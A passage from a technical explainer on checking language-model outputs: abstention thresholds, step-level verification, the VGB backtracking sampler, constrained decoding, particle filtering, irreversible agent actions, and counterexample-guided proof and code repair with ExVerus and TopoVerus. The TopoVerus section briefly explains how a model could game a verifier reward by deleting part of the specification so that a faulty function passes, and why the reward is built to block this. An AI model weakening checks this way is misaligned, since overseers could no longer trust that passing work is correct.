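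If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the precision has to exceed 50% for a task to be worth attempting. If it does four times as much harm, the precision has to exceed 80%. Even the easier task in the table has a ceiling of 69%, so it wouldn't be worth attempting with that verifier.

This rule also determines when to give up. In the mixed batch of easy and hard tasks, 51% of first-try passes are correct, but only 49% of second-try passes are. With $c = 1$, the system should therefore try each task once and abstain if nothing passes, even if samples cost nothing. Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect on HumanEval. With $c = 4$, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four models they plotted. When $c$ was high enough, the best number was zero.

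Once an output passes a pass/fail check, further samples can't raise the success rate, so the system can stop sampling. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first pass matched the planned success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

Ordinary best-of-N cannot abstain, because some output always has the highest score. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two responses. These choices show which response is better, but not whether either is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, therefore let labellers reject every response, and trained a reward model so that a score above zero means "acceptable". Their system draws small batches and stops as soon as a response scores above the threshold. If none does, it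 can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. In an experiment based on film reviews, the number of unacceptable responses that ordinary best-of-N let through more than doubled as $N$ went from 1 to 32. With a strict threshold, the new system let through 70% fewer. A setting tuned for speed instead of caution was 22% faster than the baseline.

A system that can't abstain has to consider what a retry would put in place of the rejected answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a detector that flags suspicious answers and has the model try again. Let $R$ be the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry corrects, and $D$ the share of flagged correct answers that a retry spoils. Replacing the flagged answers raises accuracy only if the share of flags that are right exceeds

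$$\frac{D}{R+D}$$

In the experiment, a retry corrected only about 12% of the wrong answers and made roughly three quarters of the correct ones wrong, so at least 85.9% of the flagged answers had to be wrong for retrying to break even. The actual figure was 87.6%. Replacing every flagged answer gained 8 questions out of 1,319, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A perfect detector would have gained at most 58 more, whereas retries that always succeeded would have gained about 415.

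## What is gained by checking partial outputs?

Rejection sampling and best-of-N check an output only after it is complete, so if the first line contains a mistake, the computation spent on the rest is wasted. A system that checks partial outputs can drop a bad start before the model continues.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. An attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, so a system that checks only finished outputs and restarts after each failure needs 9.3 attempts on average, or 93 steps. If a perfect checker examines each step and the system restarts at the first mistake, the average falls to 42 steps. If the system instead keeps the correct steps and retries only the one that failed, each step takes $1/0.8 = 1.25$ tries on average and the whole task takes 12.5 steps. For a task with 100 steps, retrying single steps takes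 125 steps on average, while checking only finished outputs takes about 490 billion.

Checking each step can also make the result more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being correct, and a checker accepts every correct step and 10% of wrong ones, with independent errors. About 97.6% of accepted steps are then correct, and all ten are correct 78% of the time. If a checker with the same error rates judged only whole outputs, 55% of the outputs it accepted would be correct. But over 100 steps, the chance that every accepted step is correct falls to 8%.

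*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies how a system should search when it can return to any earlier point. The paper proves that a system that knows the expected number of further steps from every partial solution never needs to explore several branches at once. The fastest method keeps the best partial solution so far, generates a next step from it, and moves to the result only if it is closer to the goal.

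A looser version of the method used GPT-4 to estimate how promising each partial solution was. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, it solved 81 of 100 puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, which expands several partial solutions level by level, solved 74. The looser version also used about 20% fewer tokens. A puzzle counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded. On small crosswords, the looser version solved 3 of 20 and Tree of Thoughts solved 1.

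### How likely is this start to end well?

A step can be correct and still rule out a correct final output. If the task is to make 24 from 4, 4, 6 and 8, the step 4 / 4 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of the remaining 1, 6 and 8 makes 24. A checker therefore has to judge a prefix, the part of the output written so far, by its value $V$, which is the probability that the model will reach a correct output if it continues from there.

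If a system knew these values exactly, it could choose each next token $a$ after a prefix $y$ with probability

$$P(a \mid y, \text{correct}) = P(a \mid y)\,\frac{V(ya)}{V(y)}$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. Every output would be correct on the first attempt, and the correct outputs would appear in the same proportions as under rejection sampling.

In practice, developers have to estimate the values, often by training a verifier on the success rate of sampled continuations. Small errors in these estimates can multiply. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. All strings of a's and b's should then be equally likely. But if the estimate is 5% too high whenever the prefix ends in a, a string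 of 100 a's is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ times as likely as a string of 100 b's.

That ratio compares the two most extreme strings, and the effect on a typical string is smaller. In strings of 100 letters, the a's outnumber the b's about 56% of the time instead of 46%. In strings of 10,000 letters, this happens more than 99% of the time.

An estimate can also come too late. If the verifier recognizes a bad token only after the model has written the next one, a system that never backtracks can't use the information.

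Beam search, which always keeps the highest-valued prefixes, can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose outputs are 20 binary digits, all equally likely. An output that starts with 1 always scores 1/512, while one that starts with 0 scores 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 1/512 after a 1 and only 1/1,024 after a 0, so beam search discards every prefix that starts with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes. About a third of the time, choosing each token with probability proportional to the expected score after it would produce an output that scores 1.

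### A walk that can delete its last token

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method called VGB that tolerates errors in the estimates by sometimes going back. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty output at the root and finished outputs at the tips, and takes a random walk on it. Half the time the walk stays where it is, which the proof needs. Otherwise, it chooses between two kinds of move, using the estimated values $\hat V$:

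- It deletes the last token, with weight $\hat V(y)$.
- It adds token $a$, with weight $P(a \mid y)\,\hat V(ya)$.

Suppose a prefix has an estimated value of 0.5, but the estimates for its continuations average 0.1. Deleting has weight 0.5 and adding has a total weight of 0.1, so the walk goes back five times out of six. With exact values, the two weights would be equal, because a prefix's value is the average value of its continuations.

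The walk can produce finished outputs in the right proportions even when the estimates along the way are wrong. Multiply all the weights at a prefix $y$ by $P(y)$, the probability that the model writes that prefix. This doesn't change which way the walk goes, but now the link between $y$ and $ya$ has the same weight in both directions:

$$P(ya)\,\hat V(ya)$$

In the long run, a walk with this symmetry visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished output has only one link. If the final check is exact, $\hat V$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so the link's weight is the output's own probability if the output is correct and zero if it is wrong. Errors in the other estimates affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions, but not the proportions themselves.

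Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced this kind of walk in 1989 for problems such as picking a random solution to a logical formula. A program could set the variables one at a time if it knew how many solutions each partial assignment allowed, but with approximate counts the errors build up. Sinclair and Jerrum showed that a walk that can also unset variables needs only approximate counts to sample almost perfectly. Those counts correspond to values when every output is equally likely. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the method to language models, whose outputs are not equally likely, and to graded scores.

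### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the final check is exact and that every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. A prefix that can't possibly succeed must therefore have an estimate of exactly zero. For outputs of $H$ tokens, the number of moves needed to come within $\delta$ of the right distribution grows roughly as

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

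Estimates that are off by a factor of 2 raise this bound by a factor of 16, regardless of length. The walk may stop at an unfinished output, so the system has to rerun it up to about $H$ times. But a refinement keeps the total near $H^2$.

With exact values, the walk is as likely to go back as forward, so it needs about $H^2$ moves to get $H$ tokens ahead. That is about 100 moves for the ten-step task, slightly more than restarting whole outputs takes, and about 10,000 for the 100-step task, compared with 490 billion for restarting. This kind of backtracking therefore makes most sense for long outputs that rarely succeed as a whole.

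Azarmehr and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, that small percentage errors can force a search to take exponentially long. But their estimates are of the number of steps remaining, and an adversary chooses the errors. A wrong turn may add only a few steps to a long route, and a small percentage error can hide that difference. If repeated estimates have independent random errors, averaging several of them solves the problem.

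Rohatgi and colleagues' second theorem covers estimates that are accurate only on average and systems without an exact final check. It allows many more moves, on the order of $H^5$, and guarantees less. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for at least 90% of what an ideal sampler would produce, the walk's probability is too low by a factor of at most about 53,000. That still rules out a shortfall that grows exponentially with length, but it gives little assurance to someone who wants one good answer.

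The average must also cover the prefixes of correct outputs. Training usually measures accuracy on the model's ordinary outputs, so if correct outputs are rare, a verifier can score well in training and still provide no useful information about them.

### Brackets, late feedback and speed

In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small model to write sequences of matching brackets, mostly square, and then had it complete a sequence that began with 16 round brackets. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, without an exact final check. A step here is one move of the walk or one candidate token.

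| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Choosing each token using estimated values | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Taking the best of eight candidates was the most accurate method in the table, but it kept producing the same few completions. VGB's completions were far more varied, but it needed nearly three times as much computation. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, greatly reduced the computation but lost most of VGB's advantage in a further test of how closely each method matched the right distribution.

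The reduction in steps compared with whole-output rejection was modest because the completions were only 17 tokens long. With an exact final check, VGB needed fewer steps than rejection on 10 of the 12 beginnings. On the beginning that was hardest for the model alone, VGB took 441 steps per correct completion and rejection took 981, while on the easiest VGB took 315 and rejection took 276.

VGB had a clearer advantage when feedback came late. In an artificial task, mistakes were easy to detect only at every fourth or fifth position. Once the verifier had learned to recognize them there, VGB found correct outputs faster than a method that could only move forward or start over, and its lead grew with output length.

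To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished output instead of running for the number of moves in the theorem. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the distribution, so the results support the method but don't test the guarantee. Later work applies the same idea to models that don't write from left to right. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) lets the walk hide and refill tokens in any order, and *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous data.

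### Blocking tokens is different from rejecting outputs

To enforce a format, some systems remove every option that would make a valid output impossible before the model chooses each token, then rescale the remaining probabilities. Every finished output is then valid, so the system doesn't have to discard any. But this changes how often different outputs appear, compared with generating whole outputs and rejecting the invalid ones.

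Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Outputs that start with A are valid 10% of the time, and those that start with B are always valid. Without blocking, 9% of all outputs are valid and start with A, and 10% are valid and start with B, so whole-output rejection returns a B output $10/19 \approx 53\%$ of the time. Token blocking allows both first tokens because each can lead to a valid output, so it returns a B output only 10% of the time.

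Token blocking treats A and B as having the same value, when their true values are 0.1 and 1. The distortion disappears if all the allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid output, but it can be severe if some are much less likely to. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which 17 valid strings should be equally likely, but blocking produces one of them half the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested this by having a small Qwen model write a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 ordinary samples of 32 tokens complied, so rejecting whole outputs would take more than 1,600 tries per story on average. With token blocking, one story had a character buying "two hamburgars" because the model had started a word it couldn't finish correctly. VGB could go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini judged the VGB stories more coherent over a broad range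 of settings. VGB needed only a rough guess at how often the next token would stay within the rule, not a trained verifier.

The same distinction applies to Agent-C's constrained tool calls.

### What the corrections cost

Correcting the bias from token blocking exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations of each token, and there are usually far too many to add. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a way to improve a token-blocked output gradually. The system cuts the output at a random point, writes a new ending with token blocking, and accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that corrects the bias.

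In the A and B example, suppose that each round rewrites the whole output and that blocking keeps A's valid continuations in the right proportions. The system always accepts a change from A to B, but accepts a change from B to A only one time in ten. After ten rounds, it returns a B output 47% of the time, still below the correct 53%. Rejecting whole outputs gives exactly the right proportions and takes 5.3 tries on average, so a correction like this is worthwhile only when valid outputs are much rarer.

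Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, works on many partial outputs in parallel, regularly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it to avoid the dead ends that token blocking creates. In the example, blocking removes nine tenths of A's continuations, so each A output counts a tenth as much as each B output. Nine A's and one B then give B its 53% share. But with only ten partial outputs, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and copying can't then produce one that does.

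Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove an upper limit on the error of particle filtering. Under their assumptions, a number of partial outputs proportional to $H^2$ is enough to keep the error constant as outputs get longer. The work can run in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to $H$, whereas VGB must make its roughly $H^2$ moves in sequence. They also prove that when the estimates are imperfect, any method of this kind must look ahead to work for all lengths with a fixed number of partial outputs.

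Golowich and colleagues then tried particle filtering on the MATH-500 problems, using a small Qwen model and a process reward model. With 32 partial outputs, it was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems. On ten problems, they also varied how sharply the reward model separated good partial outputs from bad ones, and found that estimates further from the true values often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial outputs but also some correct ones. Losing some correct ones matters little if the user needs only one right answer, so a theory about reproducing the whole distribution may not be the right guide for solving problems. Sharp scores are also risky, since *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that particle filtering can commit too early to a few overrated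 partial outputs.

Developers can instead do the extra work during training. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a model with token blocking on and rewards it for the quality of its finished outputs, so the model can learn to avoid starting outputs in ways that blocking would later spoil.

### When the agent can't go back

All of these methods assume that the system can delete a prefix as though the model had never written it, which is true when the prefix is only text. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it can restore only sometimes. If the shop's agent has already refunded the wrong customer, deleting the refund from its context removes the agent's record of the payment but doesn't recover the money.

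In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the database researcher Jim Gray used the term "real actions" for actions that can't be undone, such as drilling a hole in a piece of metal or firing a missile. The most anyone can do is compensate with another action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation needs its own permissions and can fail. Even if it succeeds, consequences may remain. For example, a customer who receives a refund by mistake may spend it before the shop takes it back.

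Software can sometimes make an action reversible by preparing for it, as Caper does with its snapshots. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy and a script for restoring it. External emails and payments have no such script, so the system holds them until the agents ahead in line have committed their work. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a web agent that retraces its steps in a separate browser tab and switches to that tab only if every page matches. This can return the agent to an earlier page, but it doesn't cancel an order it has placed.

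Such preparation is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and that count includes systems that can only correct their own records.

An agent can therefore search freely up to the first irreversible action, and can still retry that action while it is only a proposed tool call. Once the action is executed, the agent has to continue from its outcome. If one step of the ten-step task takes effect before anyone checks it, and a mistake there ruins the result, the task succeeds at most 80% of the time, however often the agent retries the other nine steps.

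## How are failed checks turned into repairs?

A repair loop gives the model whatever the check revealed about the mistake, usually along with the failed output, and asks for a corrected version. A system that simply samples again after a failed check discards this feedback.

Consider a Java function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list:

```java
int largest(int[] nums) {
    int max = 0;
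    int i = 0;
    while (i < nums.length) {
        if (nums[i] > max) max = nums[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return max;
}
```

It correctly returns 7 for [3, 7, 2]. For [-1, -1] it returns 0, because neither number exceeds the starting value of `max`.

The least informative feedback is "the code is wrong", which rules out one program without suggesting what to change. An error message usually gives the type of fault and the line, but this function compiles and runs, so there is no error message. A failing test is more specific because it shows that the function returned 0 for [-1, -1] when the answer should be −1. A counterexample from a verifier can look the same, but the verifier finds it by searching for an input on which this program fails. If the developer tested only lists of positive numbers, every test will pass, but the verifier can still find [-1, -1].

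Errors with a specific message seem easier to fix. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, had seven models repair their own solutions to the Python exercises in HumanEval, with up to four repairs each. The models fixed about 77% of errors involving an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Wrong answers may also be harder to fix because they often come from misunderstanding the task. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation in several languages, reports that compiler feedback raised success rates by an average of 5 percentage points. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), counterexamples from a verifier substantially improved models' attempts to infer regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), especially when the model received them in clusters.

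### Propose, check, add the counterexample

Researchers had a systematic way to use counterexamples long before language models could write code. In the 2000s, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for generating programs from specifications. A developer supplies a specification and a set of candidate programs, often in the form of one program with a gap to fill. The software keeps a list of example inputs, which starts out empty, and repeats three steps:

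1. Propose a candidate that meets the specification on every input in the list.
2. Check the candidate on all allowed inputs. If it never fails, return it.
3. Otherwise, add the input on which it failed to the list and go back to step 1.

Suppose the gap in `largest` is the starting value of `max`, and the candidates are 0, 1, −1 and the first element of the list. The software proposes 0, and the verifier returns the counterexample [-1, -1]. This list also rules out 1, because the function would return 1. Starting from −1 gives the right answer for this list, so the software proposes −1 next. The verifier then returns [-2], for which the function gives −1. Only the first element is left, and it works for every non-empty list.

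The loop must end if the set of candidates is finite and each step finishes. Every counterexample eliminates at least the candidate that failed on it, and step 1 never proposes an eliminated candidate again, so four candidates allow at most four rounds. If all four fail, the developer knows that the set contains no correct program.

If the set of candidates is infinite, the search might never end. For example, if numbers have no size limit and the starting value must be a constant, the software could try 0, −1, −2 and so on forever, because each one fails on a list of smaller numbers. With Java's 32-bit integers, the search would end at the lowest possible value, −2,147,483,648, which is a correct starting value, but reaching it one number at a time would take more than two billion rounds.

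A language model can propose the candidate programs. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes functions that guide the search for a plan. A checker tests a required property on a set of training tasks, stops at the first violation and returns it to the model. But the model's next program may still fail on earlier counterexamples. The model could add a special case for one failing input and leave another broken, or return the same program again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that when small models saw their own failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it. On one of Arimbur's problems, Llama 4 Maverick's successive programs produced a wrong answer, an undefined-name error, two more wrong answers and a timeout.

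Software can run each new program on the saved counterexamples and reject any that fails, but this can't make the model write a different program. The model also has no finite set of candidates to exhaust. Developers therefore limit the number of rounds, and reaching the limit doesn't show that no correct program exists.

### Is the program wrong, or only the proof?

Starting from `nums[0]` fixes the function, but a verifier that needs a proof for all inputs may still reject it. As with `total`, the proof needs a loop invariant. Suppose a model supplies only this one: `max` is at least as large as every element before position `i`. The invariant is true, but it's too weak, because the specification also requires the result to be an element of the list. The verifier can return this state as a counterexample:

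$$\text{nums} = [-1, -1], \quad i = 2, \quad \text{max} = 0$$

The state satisfies the invariant and the loop has finished, yet 0 isn't in the list. The corrected function starts with `max` at −1 and can never reach this state, so the program is fine, even though this looks just like the original bug. The model needs to strengthen the invariant by adding that `max` is always an element of the list.

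The list [-1, -1] therefore calls for a different response in each case. As an input to the original function, it produces a wrong result, so no valid proof exists and the program has to change. As part of an unreachable state, it shows only that the invariant is too weak. Running the program is enough to confirm a bad input, but it can be difficult to work out whether any run could reach a given state in the middle of a loop.

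An invariant can also be false. If the model had written that `max` is at least as large as every element of the list, the verifier could return the counterexample [1, 5] with `max` at 1, before the first pass. The program does reach that state, so adding conditions to the invariant won't help. The model has to replace it with one that covers only the elements the loop has examined.

### How ExVerus finds and uses counterexamples

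Verus, the verifier for Rust programs, relies on an SMT solver, which can in principle return counterexamples like these, but they are hard to use. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a maximum-finding task for which Verus generated 7,083 lines of constraints. The solver returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log containing a partial solution with a list of 1,681 elements, most without values. The only information in Verus's error message was that an invariant didn't hold at the end of the loop body.

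ExVerus has a language model write a much smaller set of constraints, using the program's own variables. The constraints cover only the failed condition and may simplify the problem, for example by assuming a two-element list. For the maximum-finding task, the solver could then return the list [-1, -1] with `i` at 1 and `max` at 0. If the solver doesn't find enough counterexamples, the model revises the constraints and tries again.

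Because the model may write the wrong constraints, ExVerus uses Verus to validate counterexamples to invariants. It copies the loop body into a separate function, places the invariants before and after it as assertions, and sets the variables to the counterexample's values. If the reported error is that the loop body breaks an invariant, these values must satisfy the assertions before the body and violate one after it. If the error is that the invariant fails before the loop starts, the values must violate the assertion before the body. Passing this test confirms that the values break the invariant, but not that the program can reach a state with those values. ExVerus uses counterexamples to other kinds of conditions only as hints, because it can't validate them.

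Next, a language model judges whether the program could reach the states. It replaces or relaxes the invariant if the program could, and strengthens it if not. The model writes several revised proofs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most validated counterexamples. ExVerus repeats this for up to ten rounds. A wrong judgement about reachability can waste rounds, but the final proof still has to pass Verus.

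Checking against the counterexamples seems to be a good way to choose among revisions. Yang and colleagues tested this on 187 proofs that each had one bad invariant. With one counterexample per proof, 71% of the revisions that ruled it out passed Verus, compared with 25% of those that didn't. Using ten counterexamples instead of one increased the number of repaired proofs only from 100 to 106.

They also compared ExVerus with two other methods. AutoVerus, an earlier system, has handwritten repair instructions for each type of error. The other, simpler method gives the model Verus's error message and asks it to try again. The table shows the share of proofs each method completed with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

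| Benchmark | Tasks | Error message only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench, translated to Verus | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| LeetCode problems | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval problems | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

On the LeetCode problems, ExVerus completed 8 proofs, the simple method completed 7, and AutoVerus completed 4. AutoVerus was at a disadvantage because its developers built it for an older version of Verus, so the simple method is the more useful comparison. However, ExVerus writes several candidates per round and may owe part of its lead to the extra attempts.

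The gain also depended on the model and the benchmark. On the easier sets, VerusBench and DafnyBench, ExVerus improved on the simple method more with DeepSeek-V3.1 than with Sonnet, while on the HumanEval problems it improved more with Sonnet. On 266 programs deliberately made harder to read, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 61.3% of the proofs with error messages alone and 81.6% with ExVerus. It completed 65.4% with a reduced version that provided unvalidated counterexamples and general advice on repairing each type of error. Most of that gain therefore came from validating the counterexamples and from the separate procedures for strengthening and replacing invariants.

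With DeepSeek-V3.1, ExVerus cost $0.04 per task and took 12 minutes, while AutoVerus cost $0.17 and took 50 minutes. With GPT-4o, the advantage was smaller. ExVerus cost $0.42, compared with $0.69 for AutoVerus, and was slightly slower.

### Teaching a model to diagnose a failed proof

A failed proof often has several errors, and fixing them in a bad order can waste the available repair rounds. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$, much like `total`. Verus reported that an invariant might fail and that the sum might overflow. A standard repair system fixed the overflow first and still had no proof after five rounds. When it fixed the invariant first, it completed the proof in five rounds, because the repaired invariant also helped rule out the overflow.

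Jiang and colleagues trained a model on records of earlier repairs to choose which error to fix next, but this choice seldom changes the outcome. They compiled records of 3,224 failed programs, showing what happened when the system fixed errors in different orders. The standard procedure never encountered more than one type of error at a time in 2,506 of these programs, and another order produced a proof that the standard one missed in only 39. On 1,270 test cases, the trained model raised the number of completed proofs from 185 to 194.

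*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) describes TopoVerus, which trains a model to diagnose a failed proof in one pass, whereas ExVerus makes separate calls to build its counterexamples. TopoVerus's model receives the failed proof and the error message, then writes a concrete program state, the steps that follow from it and the condition they violate. It then writes a repair plan and a new proof.

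The researchers began with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, and trained it on 461 examples of repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the diagnoses with the correct proofs available. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt. Leaving out the terms that concern formatting, the score is

$$R = S\,(R_{\text{pass}} + \lambda R_{\text{order}})$$

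$R_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if Verus accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. $S$ is 0 if the model changed the program or its specification, and 1 if it changed only the proof. Without $S$, the model could score well by making the theorem easier. For the version of `largest` that starts from zero, it could delete the requirement that the result be an element of the list, and Verus would accept the faulty function. This restriction also means that TopoVerus can repair only proofs, not faulty programs.

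The term $R_{\text{order}}$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, rewards the model for including the invariants from a reference proof and for putting each one after those it depends on. Sun and colleagues show why with a binary search through a sorted list. One invariant was meant to cover only the elements above position `high`, but it also included the element at `high`. When the invariants that keep the search inside the list were missing, a diagnosis identified the faulty invariant but used an element it didn't cover as evidence. With those invariants in place, the list [1, 3, 5] and the target 5 revealed the exact mistake.

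On 471 problems, TopoVerus completed 61.6% of proofs in one run of up to ten rounds, compared with 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of that lead came from the 266 deliberately obscured programs, and each model completed about half of the other 205. On 53 tasks from real systems software, TopoVerus completed only 30.2%, compared with 75.5% for Sonnet. The training did improve TopoVerus, which is the smaller model. A version trained to repair proofs with ordinary reasoning had a success rate of 39.3%, and adding the counterexample format raised it to 50.5%. Reinforcement learning based on passes alone raised it to 53.7%, and adding the reward for order raised it to 61.6%.

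TopoVerus doesn't check its counterexamples, but they can still help other models repair proofs. On 118 hard failures, DeepSeek-V4 repaired 14 proofs with ordinary diagnoses and 23 with diagnoses from TopoVerus. Sonnet's total rose from 37 to 46.

### Can models correct themselves unaided?

A model can also reread its own answer without a verifier, test or other outside information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and co-authors showing that language models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. Rereading adds no new evidence, so the model may repeat its original misunderstanding.

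The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that language models should propose solutions and sound external verifiers should check and criticize them. This keeps the model's breadth without relying on its judgement. But many tasks don't come with a sound verifier. A programmer who reports a bug rarely supplies a complete set of tests, so a coding agent often has to write its own.

A test that an agent writes for its own patch can make things worse by confirming a mistake. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that overlooks the case of an empty list, repairs the function for other lists, and then tests only those, so the patch passes with the bug still in it. In the paper's system, one agent writes a test without access to the patch, and a second revises the program but can't change the test. For a real bug in Django, a web framework, the first patch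 skipped a required check when a list was empty. The independent test caught this, and the second agent fixed it.

But separating the agents wasn't enough to make the tests reliable. On SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model solved 61.2% of the issues without a generated test, 57.3% with tests from another copy of the same model, and 65.3% with tests from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 22.2% of the Qwen tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

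Models can learn to check better. Tao and colleagues trained the test-writing agent, which raised the share of tests that met both conditions to 62.2%. They also trained the repair agent, which then solved 68.3% of issues without tests and 72.6% with them. The 72.6% also reflects the extra computation spent on writing tests and revising patches. Other projects train self-correction directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to revise its answers over several turns.

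These results are consistent with the case for external verifiers. Tao and colleagues scored the training tests against reference solutions and patches that a separate evaluator had already graded. The model therefore learned from an external check during training, but it wouldn't have that check when working on a new bug.

Models that reason at length before answering often check themselves. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 85% to 95% of these checks on mathematics problems only confirmed an earlier step, according to labels from GPT-5. They built a system that discourages a check when similar ones have rarely found errors, which used up to 20.3% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. The remaining 5% to 15% of checks did find errors, so self-checking can be worthwhile even when most checks change nothing.

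### Ten agents that check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured self-checking in ten command-line agents. These agents can get outside evidence by running tests and inspecting files, but they decide what to test and how to interpret the results.

The researchers used LLM judges to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution and to classify the result of the agent's later checks. They then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution with the benchmark's official tests. This let them separate mistakes the agent missed from mistakes it found but couldn't fix.

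The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of cases. On average, they detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. This suggests that they corrected about 30% of their wrong first solutions by checking.

When an agent reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time, but only 51.5% of the solutions that passed the agent's own checks were correct. The second figure is low because many of the first solutions were wrong and the agents accepted 38% of the wrong ones, along with about 90% of the correct ones.

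Work after the first complete solution raised the agents' success rates by 14.6 to 36.5 percentage points. The agents repaired between 24% and 76% of detected errors, and those that repaired a larger share also solved more tasks. This correlation may partly reflect general ability, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both.

Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen models to check more effectively. Each model wrote a solution, which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, checked and repaired. The researchers then trained each Qwen model on GLM-5.2's part of the runs that passed the official tests. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, 4.5 to 8.6 points more than from training on complete runs by GLM-5.2. Training on corrections to a model's own mistakes seems to have prepared it better than training on corrections to different mistakes.

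### Repair or a fresh start?

Extra attempts would raise the success rate even without feedback, so an increase after several repairs doesn't show that the feedback helped. A fair test compares repair with independent attempts, in which the model is given no information about earlier failures. The table shows the share of problems solved in three such comparisons, each with the same maximum number of attempts for both methods.

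| Study and task | Model | Fresh attempts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arimbur, Python, 5 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 93.3% |
| | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Verma, Python, 8 retries | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 74.9% | 68.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 77.8% | 73.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Li and Li, Lean proofs, 64 attempts | Qwen3.6-27B | 62.8% | 44.5% |
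| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.3% | 24.5% |

Arimbur's results are the most favourable to repair, but they don't isolate the effect of repair, because the repair runs always used the model's most likely output while the fresh attempts included random variation. Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens (112,000 compared with 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B), but the repair runs stopped after a success, while the figure for fresh attempts covers five at every problem. One fresh attempt at every problem took about 46,000 tokens and would have solved most of them, so sampling that stopped after a success would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

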